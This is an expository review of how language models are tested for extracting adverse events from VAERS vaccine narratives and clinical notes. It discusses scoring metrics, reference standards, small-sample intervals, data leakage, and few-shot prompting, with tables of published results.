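Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, tried several embedding models on pairs of medical phrases before choosing one trained on medical text. Some of their results:

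| Pair | Relation | Medical embedding | General embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack / Myocardial infarction | Same | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Liver metastases / Metastatic lesion in liver | Same | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Renal cell carcinoma / RCC | Same | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Lipoma / Atypical lipomatous tumour | Different | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Bladder / Head-and-neck | Different | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| History of diabetes / No history of diabetes | Opposite | 0.97 | 0.82 |

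The medical embedding handles synonyms and abbreviations far better than the general one. But it also scores a lipoma, a harmless lump of fat, as close to a different tumor as "liver metastases" is to a rewording of itself. A pair with opposite meanings has the highest score in the table. No cutoff can separate the matching pairs from the others, because any threshold low enough to accept "RCC" also accepts "bladder" as a match for "head-and-neck". Spaanderman and colleagues recommend fixed answer categories wherever negation or uncertainty matters.

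One way to score a list is to match each reference item with its most similar output item and average the similarities, do the same in the other direction, and average the two figures. Suppose the reference lists pyrexia, dizziness and injection site pain, and the model extracts fever, dizziness and arm pain. If the similarities are 0.9, 1 and 0.8, the score is 0.9. If the model had missed the fever, pyrexia would still be matched with the nearest remaining item, at a similarity of 0.6, say. The score would fall only to 0.85, whereas recall, counting similar terms as matches, would fall from 1 to 0.67.

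He and colleagues scored one set of phrases extracted by GPT-4 Turbo in three ways, none of which measures the share of phrases that were correct. The phrases scored 0.47 on BLEU, which is based on matching runs of up to four words; 0.78 on cosine similarity; and 0.86 on fuzzy matching, which allows small differences in wording.

### What the reference standard contains

Spans that annotators mark in the narrative can be used to test whether a model finds the relevant words. *Lessons learned from annotation of VAERS reports on adverse events* (Sankaranarayanapillai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how hard the marking is. Two annotators with domain expertise had to separate new events from the patient's history ("left cva and a fib") and from plans that might never have been carried out. On the first ten reports, their agreement was 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.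 Kappa rose to 0.86 after they refined the rules and revised their annotations. Because the second figure was measured after discussion, it is a weaker guide than the first to how closely two people would agree on a new report.

VAERS's own codes are free and exist for every report, but scoring a model against them measures only how closely its coding matches that of VAERS coders. *Adverse events affecting recovery from seasonal influenza vaccination in the hypertensive population* describes the terms as fragmented into signs, symptoms, diagnoses, investigations and procedures, so a model asked only for symptoms will seem to miss a lumbar puncture. *Real-world pharmacovigilance reports of hepatitis A inactivated and hepatitis B (recombinant) vaccine* cautions that the terms are not necessarily medically confirmed diagnoses, so matching a code does not confirm an illness.

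He and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their annotators took the VAERS terms for each report one at a time and marked the words behind them, ignoring procedures and negative test results. If the original coder had missed a symptom, the annotators had no term to mark it under, so a model that correctly extracted it could lose points. Three graduate students each marked about a third of the reports and a senior annotator reviewed their work, so the study has no measure of how often two people working independently would have agreed. The team also dropped 23 of the original 500 reports because it could not settle the uncertain cases in them.

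Dropping hard cases makes a reference standard cleaner and the test easier. *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?* (Leaman, Islamaj and Lu, 2026) treats high agreement between annotators as necessary but not sufficient, because simplifying the task can raise agreement by removing ambiguity that real text contains.

Expert consensus, in which several qualified people answer separately and then settle their differences, comes closest to testing clinical meaning. Because it is slow and expensive, a second expert often reviews only part of the data. For one of the tasks in Spaanderman and colleagues' study, a medical student annotated all 1,252 melanoma reports and a PhD student independently reviewed 120 of them. Experts may also know things that aren't in the text. In *Validating a Framework for Coding Patient-Reported Health Information*, a patient's "loss of blood"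 was coded as Rectal bleeding because the patient had clarified the source. The reviewers set such items aside. If they had kept them, a model given only the phrase could have found the expected answer only by luck.

### What a small test can establish

Suppose a model codes 90 of 100 phrases correctly. If those phrases are a random sample of the ones it will meet in use, its long-run accuracy is probably near 90%, but how near? A standard answer is Wilson's score interval, where p is the observed share, n is the number of phrases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

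(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a model gets 90 of 100 phrases right, the 95% Wilson interval is 0.885 ± 0.060, or about 83% to 94%. The model gets about one phrase in six wrong at the low end of that range and about one in eighteen at the high end. The interval runs from 60% to 98% for 9 right out of 10, and from 88% to 92% for 900 out of 1,000.

Small tests are even worse at distinguishing between two models. Suppose a second model gets 85 of the same 100 phrases right. The comparison depends on the phrases that only one of the models gets right. If there are 15 of these, split 10 to 5, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

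The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but events from one report usually aren't. A model that misreads a long narrative may get six events wrong at once. The bootstrap, which Spaanderman and colleagues used for their intervals, can account for this by resampling whole reports. The researcher randomly draws the same number of reports from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. The bootstrap also works for F1, which has no simple interval formula. Neither method corrects for errors in the reference standard, or for test reports that differ from the ones the institution receives.

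### When the test repeats the training data

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the task. Researchers usually split one annotated collection at random, fine-tune the model on most of it and test on the rest. Different patients use the same phrases, so the same phrase with the same code often appears in both the training and test sets.

Miftahutdinov and Tutubalina (2019), in *Deep Neural Models for Medical Concept Normalization in User-Generated Texts*, measured how much duplicate phrases raise accuracy on CADEC, a collection of patients' forum posts about medicines. They wrote a simple program that looked up each test phrase among the training phrases and copied the code given there. On random splits, the program was right 66% of the time. After they removed the duplicates and split the data again, its accuracy fell to zero, and the accuracy of BERT, a 2018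 language model, fell from 88.7% to 79.8%.

The higher figure measures performance on mostly familiar wording. It has some value because real reports also often repeat terms like "fever" and "headache", but the lower figure is a better guide to performance on new wording.

A new phrase can also have a familiar code, so Leaman and colleagues measure overlap at four levels: all the words in the text, the words inside marked phrases, whole phrases, and concepts. The last level matters most for rare events. *Generalizing over Long Tail Concepts for Medical Term Normalization* (Portelli, Scaboro and colleagues, 2022) divided CADEC's test phrases by whether their PT had appeared in training. A fine-tuned classifier scored over 80% on the PTs it had seen and 0% on the others. Fewer than 5% of the test phrases belonged to unseen PTs, so the overall score could stay above 75% even though the model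 got all of those phrases wrong. The whole collection contains 488 PTs, about 2% of the dictionary, so a dangerous new reaction could easily have a PT that isn't in it.

Even when a model works from a prompt alone, test answers can leak in through the prompt. Researchers may take its worked examples from the test reports, or adjust its instructions until the model extracts those reports correctly. For liver tumors, Spaanderman and colleagues alternately refined the prompt and the reference annotations, using each to revise the other, and the best score there, 0.95, was the highest in their study. The refinement may account for part of that score, unless they tested the model on reports they hadn't used for refinement.

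Overlap between the test reports and the model's original training text is harder to rule out. That text may include public VAERS narratives, and outsiders often can't check. An institution can avoid the problem by testing on its own unpublished reports or on reports that arrived after the model's release.

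## How well do language models find adverse events in VAERS narratives?

Much of the evidence comes from the 91 influenza-vaccine reports in the AE-GPT study, all chosen for Guillain-Barré syndrome or related symptoms. *Extracting postmarketing adverse events from safety reports* (Du, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) had already used the same reports, in which annotators marked six kinds of phrase, including nervous-system events and expressions of time. Most of the stronger systems in the 2021 study were versions of BERT, which labels words already in a text and so can't return a phrase the reporter didn't write.

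The best strict F1, which requires exact phrase boundaries, was 0.68. It came from combining BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical papers, with VAERS BERT, a version adapted to vaccine reports. A larger VAERS BERT had the best relaxed F1, which requires only an overlap, at 0.81.

### AE-GPT on the same reports

Li and colleagues reused the 91 reports for their AE-GPT study, with 72 for training and 19 for testing. They first tried each model without training it on the reports. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to list all six kinds of phrase in a single request, but sent Llama 2 a separate request for each kind. The prompts named the categories but didn't define them.

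The researchers then fine-tuned every model except GPT-4, for which OpenAI did not yet offer fine-tuning. Each training example for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 consisted of a report, a request for one kind of phrase, and the annotators' answer. The scores below combine all six kinds of phrase and are averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Strict F1, untuned | Strict F1, fine-tuned | Relaxed F1, untuned | Relaxed F1, fine-tuned |
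|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (largest version) | 0 | 0.436 | 0 | 0.540 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.183 | **0.704** | 0.329 | **0.816** |
| GPT-4 | 0.308 | not available | 0.515 | not available |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.160 | 0.046 | 0.269 | 0.101 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.134 | 0.070 | 0.221 | 0.118 |

All these models are obsolete, and the table is a poor guide to how a model released in 2026 would score. It is more useful as an example of how a small test set limits comparisons between models. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5, called AE-GPT, beat the best BERT systems by 0.02 on strict matching and by less than 0.01 on relaxed matching. With 19 test reports, these differences are too small to show which is better.

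The untuned scores also understate how well the models could find adverse events. GPT-4's strict F1 for procedures was 0.02, but the annotators counted "flu shot" and "hospitalized" as procedures, and the prompt gave no indication of this. On nervous-system events, a category whose name is closer to self-explanatory, GPT-4 reached 0.46 strict and 0.66 relaxed. Some of the gap between untuned and fine-tuned models therefore exists because the untuned models did not know the annotators' rules. Stating those rules in the prompt might have closed part of the gap, but the study did not try this.

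### Why did fine-tuning make Llama 2 worse?

Training on the same 72 reports raised GPT-3.5's strict F1 from 0.18 to 0.70 but lowered Llama 2 7B's from 0.16 to 0.05. Li and colleagues suggest several explanations for Llama's drop but don't test them. The model may have reached the limit of what it could learn about the task, the training format may not have suited it, or its design may be less adaptable than GPT's. They also mention overfitting. A model with seven billion parameters can memorize 72 reports instead of learning the general task, and may then do worse on the 19 reports it hasn't seen.

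Another weakness of the experiment is that the settings changed along with the model, which could account for some of the drop. Untuned Llama 2 ran at a temperature of 0.6 with answers limited to 512 tokens (fragments of text), while the fine-tuned version ran at 1.0 with a limit of 4,096. The higher temperature adds randomness, and the longer limit lets a model that hasn't learned when to stop keep generating text. GPT-3.5 also ran at a higher temperature after fine-tuning but still improved, so the settings are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

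A later study by some of the same researchers suggests that the amount of data matters, though it doesn't settle the matter. *Improving Entity Recognition Using Ensembles of Deep Learning and Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Viswaroopan and colleagues, 2024) used thousands of annotated texts and kept the temperature at 1 for every Llama 2 run. Fine-tuning helped this time, raising strict F1 from 0.08 to 0.16 for the 7B model and from 0.18 to 0.30 for the 13B model. These scores are still poor, and the task was different and easier, with three kinds of phrase instead of six.

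Anyone who fine-tunes a local model on a small set of reports should at least run the original model on the same test reports with the same settings, because otherwise they may not notice if the training made the model worse.

### What AE-GPT missed

The study's error counts are more informative than its F1 scores. In the 19 test reports, the annotators marked 709 phrases and AE-GPT returned 663.

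| Kind of phrase | Marked by annotators | Missed | Found with wrong boundaries | Returned with no match in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous-system events | 175 | 30 (17%) | 28 (16%) | 15 of 169 (9%) |
| Other adverse events | 169 | 63 (37%) | 12 (7%) | 21 of 132 (16%) |
| Procedures | 156 | 46 (29%) | 4 (3%) | 28 of 140 (20%) |
| Expressions of time | 141 | 22 (16%) | 21 (15%) | 6 of 130 (5%) |
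| Investigations | 66 | 6 (9%) | 13 (20%) | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Social circumstances | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 2 |

AE-GPT missed 63 of the 169 "other" adverse events, more than a third. It mostly left them out rather than labeling them as nervous-system events. Only one of the 169 phrases it returned as nervous-system events had the right words but the wrong label, as did three of the 132 it returned as "other."

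A likely reason is that the reports all concern one syndrome, so phrases for weakness and numbness recur throughout the training set, whereas "other" covers events as different as diarrhea and chest pain, with few examples of each. This is a problem for a safety tool because an unexpected reaction to a vaccine would usually fall under "other".

Wrong boundaries can cause important symptoms to be lost. The model often broke "unable to move his hands, arms or legs" into "unable to move his hands" and "arms or legs". Under relaxed matching, the first fragment counts as a correct extraction. The second describes no event, so the extracted data omits the paralysis of the legs, a typical sign of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

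AE-GPT also tended to mark general words such as "injection" or "vaccinated" and skip the name of the vaccine that followed. Each such mistake counts twice, as a false positive and a false negative. The names it missed included "flu vax" and "IV immunoglobulin", a common treatment for the syndrome.

AE-GPT's 0.704 comes from long accounts of serious illness, which are not typical of VAERS. The test set contains about 18 adverse events per report, against a median of five labeled symptoms in SYMPCODER, and most VAERS reports describe something minor. AE-GPT might well do better on minor reports, such as a sore arm that heals within days, because they are easier, but omissions matter most in the serious ones.

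### VAERS reports mixed with tweets

Li, Viswaroopan and colleagues combined 621 VAERS reports, 9,133 tweets and 131 Reddit posts about COVID-19 vaccines. Annotators marked the vaccine, the dose ("2nd dose") and the adverse events. They left out adjectives such as "mild" and events that happened to anyone other than the vaccinated person. The researchers used 80% of the data for training, 10% for adjusting the models and 10% for testing. These are the scores for adverse events alone.

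| System | Strict F1 | Relaxed F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, untuned | 0.270 | 0.417 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 0.274 | 0.348 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 0.288 | 0.368 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 0.632 | 0.648 |
| Recurrent neural network (an older design) | 0.763 | 0.871 |
| BioBERT | 0.786 | 0.905 |
| Vote among GPT-3.5, the recurrent network and BioBERT | 0.925 | 0.934 |

BioBERT, with about 110 million parameters, easily beat a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. In this comparison, a small BERT-type model was the better choice for an institution that has thousands of annotated reports and only wants to mark phrases. It also needs little computing power to run locally. Its advantage depends on the annotations, which an untuned language model doesn't need.

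The best result in the table, 0.925 for the vote among three systems, needs some caution. The pooled test doesn't give a separate score for VAERS, which supplied only about 6% of the texts, so the result mostly reflects performance on tweets. The researchers also kept only texts that contained at least one adverse-event keyword, which removes the texts where a model would have to return nothing.

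The strict score is also hard to reconcile with the study's error counts. In the test set, the annotators marked 811 adverse events and the combined system returned 792 phrases. Of those, 41 matched nothing and 37 had the wrong boundaries, which leaves at most 714 exact matches and a strict F1 of about 0.89, still a good result.

The system's F1 is also oddly high given that the annotators' agreement with each other on adverse events was only 0.73. Agreement statistics and F1 are different measures, but a system that matches the reference much more closely than the annotators match each other has probably learned these particular annotators' habits.

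The combined system missed 74 of the 811 adverse events, including "flu-like symptoms", "shaky", "achiness" and "a knot in my hairline". Patients write one-off descriptions like the last one, which are unlikely to appear in any training set.

### Nobody has published a test of current models

No study published by early December 2026 appears to measure how well a current model finds adverse events in VAERS narratives. The newest model in a published VAERS extraction test seems to be GPT-4o, a 2024 model used in the SYMPCODER study. That study combines finding events with choosing MedDRA terms. GAMedX, which also used 91 VAERS reports, scored its output with ROUGE and cosine similarity, so its results can't be compared with phrase-level F1 scores.

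The same gap exists for drugs, where it is easier to explain. The FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), the agency's database for medicines, received more than two million reports in 2025, according to *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026). But the public files leave out the narratives, as *Identifying Sex Differences in Adverse Events Reported on Opioid Drugs* notes, so outside researchers have no text to extract from. *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, for example, worked around this by assembling 140 FAERS cases from the structured files.

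Recent studies of both databases mostly concern tasks that come after finding the event. In *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models which drug was the main suspect. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports*, Abate, Poncato and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini judge whether the vaccine was the cause in 150 VAERS cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination.

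FDA staff can see the FAERS narratives, and an FDA team has tested models on them, but for summarizing them rather than extracting data. The agency also hosts an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, which *LLM and CQL computable phenotypes for myocarditis adverse event feature and outcome* used to look for features of myocarditis. The model's input was paragraphs that a program had generated from structured health records, and these paragraphs are much tidier than patients' own writing.

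Newer models probably do better than GPT-4 did in 2023, particularly at following a detailed definition of what to mark, but how much better they do on VAERS narratives is unknown.

### What clinical notes add

Kim and colleagues counted 26 studies of hospital notes among the 83 in their review, more than for any other kind of source. Results vary widely. At the high end, one study reached an F1 of 0.921 for finding adverse drug reactions, using GPT-4 and a prompt that included error correction. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* (Zitu, Owen and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark covering health records, medical literature and social media. Given five worked examples, GPT-4 scored about 92% on it for names of medicines but only 52–69% for adverse events.

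That difference is unsurprising. A medicine has a few names, and an adverse event can be almost any description of something going wrong.

Scores fall further when a system also has to link the event to a drug. Katz and colleagues (2026) measured the whole process on notes known to contain an adverse drug event and found a mean relaxed F1 of 0.455. Linking the event to the drug was the step that limited the score.

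The largest recent test across institutions is *irAE-GPT* (Bejan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the records of 442 patients. It concerns immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that free the immune system to attack tumors but sometimes cause it to attack healthy organs too. For each note, a prompt without worked examples listed the possible immune-related events, with synonyms for some, and asked for a yes or no on whether the patient had experienced each one because of the drug.

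| Source | Patients | Notes per patient | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt University Medical Center | 100 | 264 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| University of California, San Francisco | 70 | 7 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| Roche clinical trials | 272 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.92 |

The Roche documents are the most similar to safety reports, since each is a single narrative about one patient, written and reviewed by the sponsor's physicians and scientists. The models found 92% of the events in these documents, but more than half of their positive answers were wrong. GPT-4o did best overall.

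The precision figures aren't a reliable forecast for VAERS data, because the two tasks differ in what counts as an error. Bejan and colleagues reviewed 261 notes behind the false positives. In 186 of them (71%), the event was real but the note gave another cause or none. These would be correct extractions in VAERS, where an adverse event needs no causal link. Another 22 (8%) were true immune-related events that the human annotators had missed. In the 44 cases (17%) that would still be errors in VAERS, the event was hypothetical or uncertain, or had happened to someone else.

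Models in this literature often over-report adverse events. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* describes a hospital comparison in which a language model flagged about 95% of the cases with adverse events (its sensitivity, or recall) and left about 94% of event-free cases unflagged (its specificity), but only about 15% of its flags were correct.

When an event is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 hospital stays involve the event, and a model flags 95 of them along with 6% of the other 9,900. That produces 594 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in seven is correct. The same would happen if a model searched all VAERS reports for one rare syndrome. The problem matters less for general extraction, since nearly every report describes at least one event.

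There is less evidence on open-weight models. Bejan and colleagues calculated that Mistral OpenOrca, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, had an average F1 of 0.26 at one Boston hospital and 0.29 at another on four immune-related events. Their own GPT results on the same events averaged 0.60 to 0.73, but the hospitals, patients and reference standards were all different, so the gap can't be attributed to the models alone.

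### Negation

An obvious mistake is to extract fever from "no fever", but the published VAERS studies don't measure how often models do this. AE-GPT and the ensemble study both group denied symptoms with other false positives. Bejan and colleagues' 17% figure covers events that a note described as possible or hypothetical, which is a related but different problem.

The word "not" in a VAERS narrative doesn't always mean that an event didn't happen. Sankaranarayanapillai and colleagues, who annotated 50 long reports from the same family of influenza cases, quote the line "the outcome of the cataplexy was not recovered/not resolved", which uses wording from the standard list of outcomes. The cataplexy, a sudden loss of muscle tone, did happen and hadn't gone away. A model that treats "not" as a denial would miss this continuing adverse event. Plans cause a similar confusion. One report says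 that physiotherapy visits "will be two times per week", but they may or may not have taken place.

### Medical and family history

Clinicians often begin narratives with the patient's past illnesses, sometimes followed by relatives' illnesses. The 50 annotated reports include a childhood penicillin allergy that led to respiratory arrest, a hernia repaired years before, a "strong family history of diabetes mellitus and stroke", and a relative who died of a cerebral aneurysm. Listing these as events after a flu shot would make a case look far worse than it was. The respiratory arrest would be the most misleading, because respiratory arrest is also a plausible complication of severe Guillain-Barré syndrome.

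Sankaranarayanapillai and colleagues found that excluding history was difficult and slow even for annotators with medical knowledge. Annotators in the ensemble study were told to skip other people's symptoms, but the study did not count how often its models included them. The evidence that models make this mistake therefore comes mainly from the clinical notes, where irAE-GPT sometimes attributed to the patient an event that wasn't the patient's.

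### Timing

AE-GPT did best on expressions of time, with a strict F1 of 0.76 and a relaxed F1 of 0.89. But it only had to find phrases such as "for 3 days", not identify which symptom had lasted three days.

Matching times to the right events is much harder. *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) tested nine language models on extracting side effects from text written by patients, with physicians' annotations as the reference. Across models, F1 ranged from 0.19 to 0.48 for the duration of a side effect and from 0.13 to 0.75 for its frequency. The models were substantially better at naming the side effect. Patients tend to describe what a side effect felt like and leave out when it started or how often it came back, so there is often little to extract.

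VAERS reports have the same gaps. Many events in the annotated sample have no time attached, and some dates are vague. One patient's symptoms "began in late September / early October", and another patient received the vaccine "on an unknown date". If a field accepts only a full date, a model has to leave the first case blank or make up a day. Some reports also describe the same episode more than once, which makes it unclear whether, for example, a patient was weak once or twice.

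### Long reports

The longest description VAERS permits is 32,000 characters, or roughly 8,000 tokens. The version of GPT-3.5 used in irAE-GPT accepts about 16,000 tokens, so input limits are no longer a problem for a single report. The greater worry is that a model will miss some events in a report that contains many, such as 40. The AE-GPT and ensemble studies don't break down their scores by report length, so they don't show whether models miss more in longer reports.

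False flags add up in records made up of many documents, like those of the Vanderbilt patients. GPT-4o wrongly flagged any given event in about 3% of the notes where it was absent. Across 264 notes, that comes to about eight false flags per event for each patient, so counting a patient as positive after a single flagged note would have been useless. The researchers got the best F1 by requiring 18 flagged notes for GPT-4o and six for GPT-3.5.

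They chose those thresholds on the same patients they then used for scoring, so the Vanderbilt results are probably somewhat inflated. Thresholds that high also discard events that a doctor mentioned only once or twice. Most VAERS reports are a single narrative and don't need a threshold, but serious cases can come with hospital records, and a tool that reads those page by page will accumulate false flags in the same way.

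## Do examples in the prompt make extraction more accurate?

Adding worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy in most published tests, by anything from almost nothing to more than 20 points. The gain depends on which examples the prompt contains and how clear its instructions already are. Zero-shot prompting gives the model no examples, one-shot gives it one, and few-shot gives it several, commonly two to five. Adding examples requires only a few reports with their correct answers, while fine-tuning requires annotated reports, computing power and someone to run the training.

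Examples in the prompt change the text that the model continues, without changing the model's parameters. If the prompt contains three reports, each followed by an answer in the same form, the model is likely to answer the next report in that form too. Researchers call this in-context learning. The effect ends with the prompt, so the examples must be included again with every new report.

### What an example can teach

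Here is a zero-shot prompt for the invented narrative about the flu shot:

```
List every adverse event in the vaccine report below. For each event,
give the reporter's own words, a medical term and the day it began.
Return only JSON.
```

Report: Flu shot Tuesday. Woke up Wednesday with my arm on fire and
felt woozy, no fever. Had migraines for years.
```

A capable model would probably return the arm pain and the dizziness. But the prompt doesn't specify whether an old condition such as the migraines counts, or what to do with a symptom the reporter denies. "A medical term" could mean Dizziness, Vertigo or Lightheadedness. The few-shot version keeps the instruction and adds three more invented reports:

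```
List every adverse event in the vaccine report below. For each event,
give the reporter's own words, a medical term and the day it began.
Return only JSON.
```

Example 1
Report: Shingles shot Monday. My head was pounding by bedtime, no
rash. Bad back since 2015.
Output: [{"words": "head was pounding", "term": "Headache",
          "began": "Monday"}]

Example 2
Report: Tetanus shot Friday. Threw up and had the runs on Sunday,
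probably something I ate.
Output: [{"words": "Threw up", "term": "Vomiting",
          "began": "Sunday"},
         {"words": "had the runs", "term": "Diarrhoea",
          "began": "Sunday"}]

Example 3
Report: Pneumonia shot last week. No problems at all, just asking
whether I need another dose.
Output: []

Report to process: Flu shot Tuesday. Woke up Wednesday with my arm on
fire and felt woozy, no fever. Had migraines for years.
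```

The first answer leaves out the rash that the reporter denied and the back trouble that came before the vaccine. The second lists two events from one sentence, regardless of the reporter's guess about the cause. "Diarrhoea" is the British spelling that MedDRA uses for its Preferred Terms. The third is an empty list, which shows that a report can contain no adverse events. All three answers use the same field names in the same order, which makes the output easier for another program to read.

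Examples are especially useful for choices that differ between organizations. When Sankaranarayanapillai and colleagues annotated VAERS reports, they treated "physical and occupational therapy" as two events, Physiotherapy and Occupational therapy. A safety office that wants only symptoms would leave both out. One example can show the model which practice to follow and that the phrase needs splitting.

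Three examples can't teach a model MedDRA's vocabulary. The ones above contain three of about 27,000 Preferred Terms, and neither "woozy" nor "on fire" appears in them. If the model connects "woozy" with Dizziness, it does so from its original training. The examples also don't help it decide whether "arm on fire" means pain in the limb or pain at the injection site. They can show that the output should use MedDRA's wording, but the model may still return a plausible term that MedDRA doesn't contain.

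### One example against three on VAERS reports

Ghali and colleagues tested the effect of extra examples on two open-weight models with about seven billion parameters each, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. The prompt in their system, GAMedX, has four parts: a general instruction, a schema listing each field and its value type, constraints on the output format, and the worked examples. They set the temperature to 0.1 to limit randomness.

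The evaluation used 2,001 synthetic transcripts of medical visits from a 2023 data competition and 91 VAERS reports about influenza vaccines. The models had to extract nervous-system events from the VAERS reports. The one-shot prompt had a single basic example, and the few-shot prompt added two harder ones. The scores are ROUGE F1, which measures word overlap between the output and a reference answer.

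| Model | Examples | Transcripts, ROUGE-1 | VAERS, ROUGE-1 | VAERS, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 97% | 58% | 57% |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 98% | 63% | 62% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 97% | 60% | 59% |
| Gemma 7B | 3 | 98% | 63% | 62% |

On VAERS, the two extra examples raised ROUGE-1 by five points for Mistral and three for Gemma. The transcripts are easy, so they left almost no room for improvement. In the paper's printed sample, a doctor gives the patient's name, age, diagnosis and symptoms in one sentence, and the correct answer repeats them nearly word for word.

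The table doesn't show how much examples help compared with none. Ghali and colleagues tried prompts with zero to five examples but published scores only for one and three, which they chose based on the results. The paper doesn't mention using a separate set of reports for this choice, so the few-shot scores may be slightly too high. The examples also got harder as their number increased, so three basic examples might have done no better than one.

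The paper gives no confidence intervals. If the scores of individual VAERS reports typically fall 25 points above or below the average, the 95% interval for an average over 91 reports would be about five points either way, as large as Mistral's whole gain. Comparing the two prompts report by report would be more precise, but requires the individual scores. The paper also reports no human review of the outputs, so it is unclear whether the extra points come from events that a safety analyst would care about.

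### Did everyday language cause the low scores?

Ghali and colleagues attribute the low VAERS scores to the need to translate everyday language into medical terms. In their example, "Pt started feeling dizzy" should produce "Dizziness". This explanation depends on what the reference answers contained, which is unclear from the paper.

It describes the 91 reports as similar to those of the AE-GPT study and cites that study. But the AE-GPT annotations are phrases taken directly from the reports. In a training example that Li and colleagues print, the nervous-system events are "Guillain Barre Syndrome", "quadriplegic" and "GBS", and the format used for one of the models also records where in the report each begins. A model could match these answers by copying the right words, and it would lose points for changing them, for example from "quadriplegic" to "quadriplegia".

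If Ghali and colleagues used those annotations unchanged, their explanation is the reverse of what happened, and other causes are more likely. The paper's task description asks for adverse events after vaccination in general, while the reference annotations cover only nervous-system events. If the prompt also asked for all adverse events, a model that correctly listed diarrhea would have lost points for it.

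The "Dizziness" example suggests instead that the reference answers use standard terms, because the word doesn't appear in the sentence. The researchers may have converted the annotations to these terms or used the codes that VAERS publishes. The ROUGE scores are weak evidence against the published codes. VAERS lists its codes alphabetically, while a model usually lists events in the order they appear in the text. If the reference answers were the published codes, ROUGE-L, which depends on word order, should be well below ROUGE-1. It is only one point lower in every row, which suggests that the reference answers mostly followed the order of the text or were very short. Only the reference file could confirm which terms the researchers used.

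### Rules and examples, added one at a time

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving large language models for clinical named entity recognition via prompt engineering*, ran a more informative test on the 91 annotated reports. They built the prompt up in steps and scored GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after each step. The baseline prompt named the kinds of phrase to find and the output format. They then added definitions and rules from the annotation guidelines, then rules targeting the models' mistakes on the training reports. Finally, they added one or five annotated examples, drawn at random from the training reports. They did not use the test reports to build any of the prompts.

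| Prompt | GPT-3.5, relaxed F1 | GPT-4, relaxed F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task and output format only | 0.288 | 0.583 |
| Plus definitions and annotation rules | 0.359 | 0.660 |
| Plus rules based on observed errors | 0.431 | 0.686 |
| Plus worked examples | 0.676 | 0.736 |

The AE-GPT study left open how much a fuller prompt would help. Here, the written rules alone raised GPT-4's F1 by 0.10. Precision rose from 0.60 to 0.73 and recall from 0.57 to 0.65, so GPT-4 extracted fewer wrong phrases and found more of the right ones.

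The examples then added only 0.05 for GPT-4, but 0.25 for GPT-3.5. One possible reason is that GPT-4 could already follow written rules, while GPT-3.5 needed to see them applied. Examples teach some of the same things as rules, so they would probably have added more if they had come first.

### Fifteen open-weight models and six ways of prompting

Spaanderman and colleagues ran the largest comparison of prompting methods on open-weight models. They used about 4,000 pathology and radiology reports from hospitals in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic, divided into seven datasets. The reports were in Dutch, English or Czech. Each of 15 models processed each dataset with six prompting methods, which makes 630 experiments, all without fine-tuning:

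- Zero-shot: the task description and the report.
- One-shot: one randomly chosen example added.
- Few-shot: three randomly chosen examples.
- Chain-of-thought: the few-shot prompt, plus an instruction to reason step by step and examples that show the reasoning.
- Self-consistency: several chain-of-thought runs at slightly different temperatures, followed by a majority vote or the most representative answer.
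- Prompt graph: a series of smaller questions, in which later questions can depend on earlier answers.

A prompt graph for a vaccine report might start with whether the reporter describes any adverse event and, only after a "yes", move on to when it began and whether the patient recovered. Someone has to design the sequence of questions by hand for each task.

The researchers scored each field with a measure suited to its type, such as balanced accuracy for fixed categories, and averaged the scores across fields. They then ranked the six methods for each of the 105 combinations of model and dataset.

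| Method | Times ranked first | Gain over zero-shot (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt graph | 37 | 12.7% (8.6 to 16.8) |
| Few-shot | 28 | 5.1% (2.4 to 7.8) |
| One-shot | 13 | 6.5% (0.8 to 12.3) |
| Self-consistency | 11 | 6.1% (2.4 to 9.9) |
| Chain-of-thought | 10 | 8.2% (2.2 to 14.2) |
| Zero-shot | 6 | – |

If all six methods were equally good, each would rank first about 17 times. Zero-shot prompting ranked first only six times, which is good evidence that adding something to the bare instruction usually helps.

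The paper introduces the gains as the improvement from using the best method for each combination, so each figure seems to cover only the cases in which that method won. This would explain how one example could show a larger gain than three while winning less than half as often. It would also mean that an institution that picks few-shot prompting in advance should expect an average gain of less than 5.1%, because another method may work better on its task. The abstract gives 13% for both prompt graphs and few-shot prompting, which doesn't match the 5.1% for few-shot prompting in the results.

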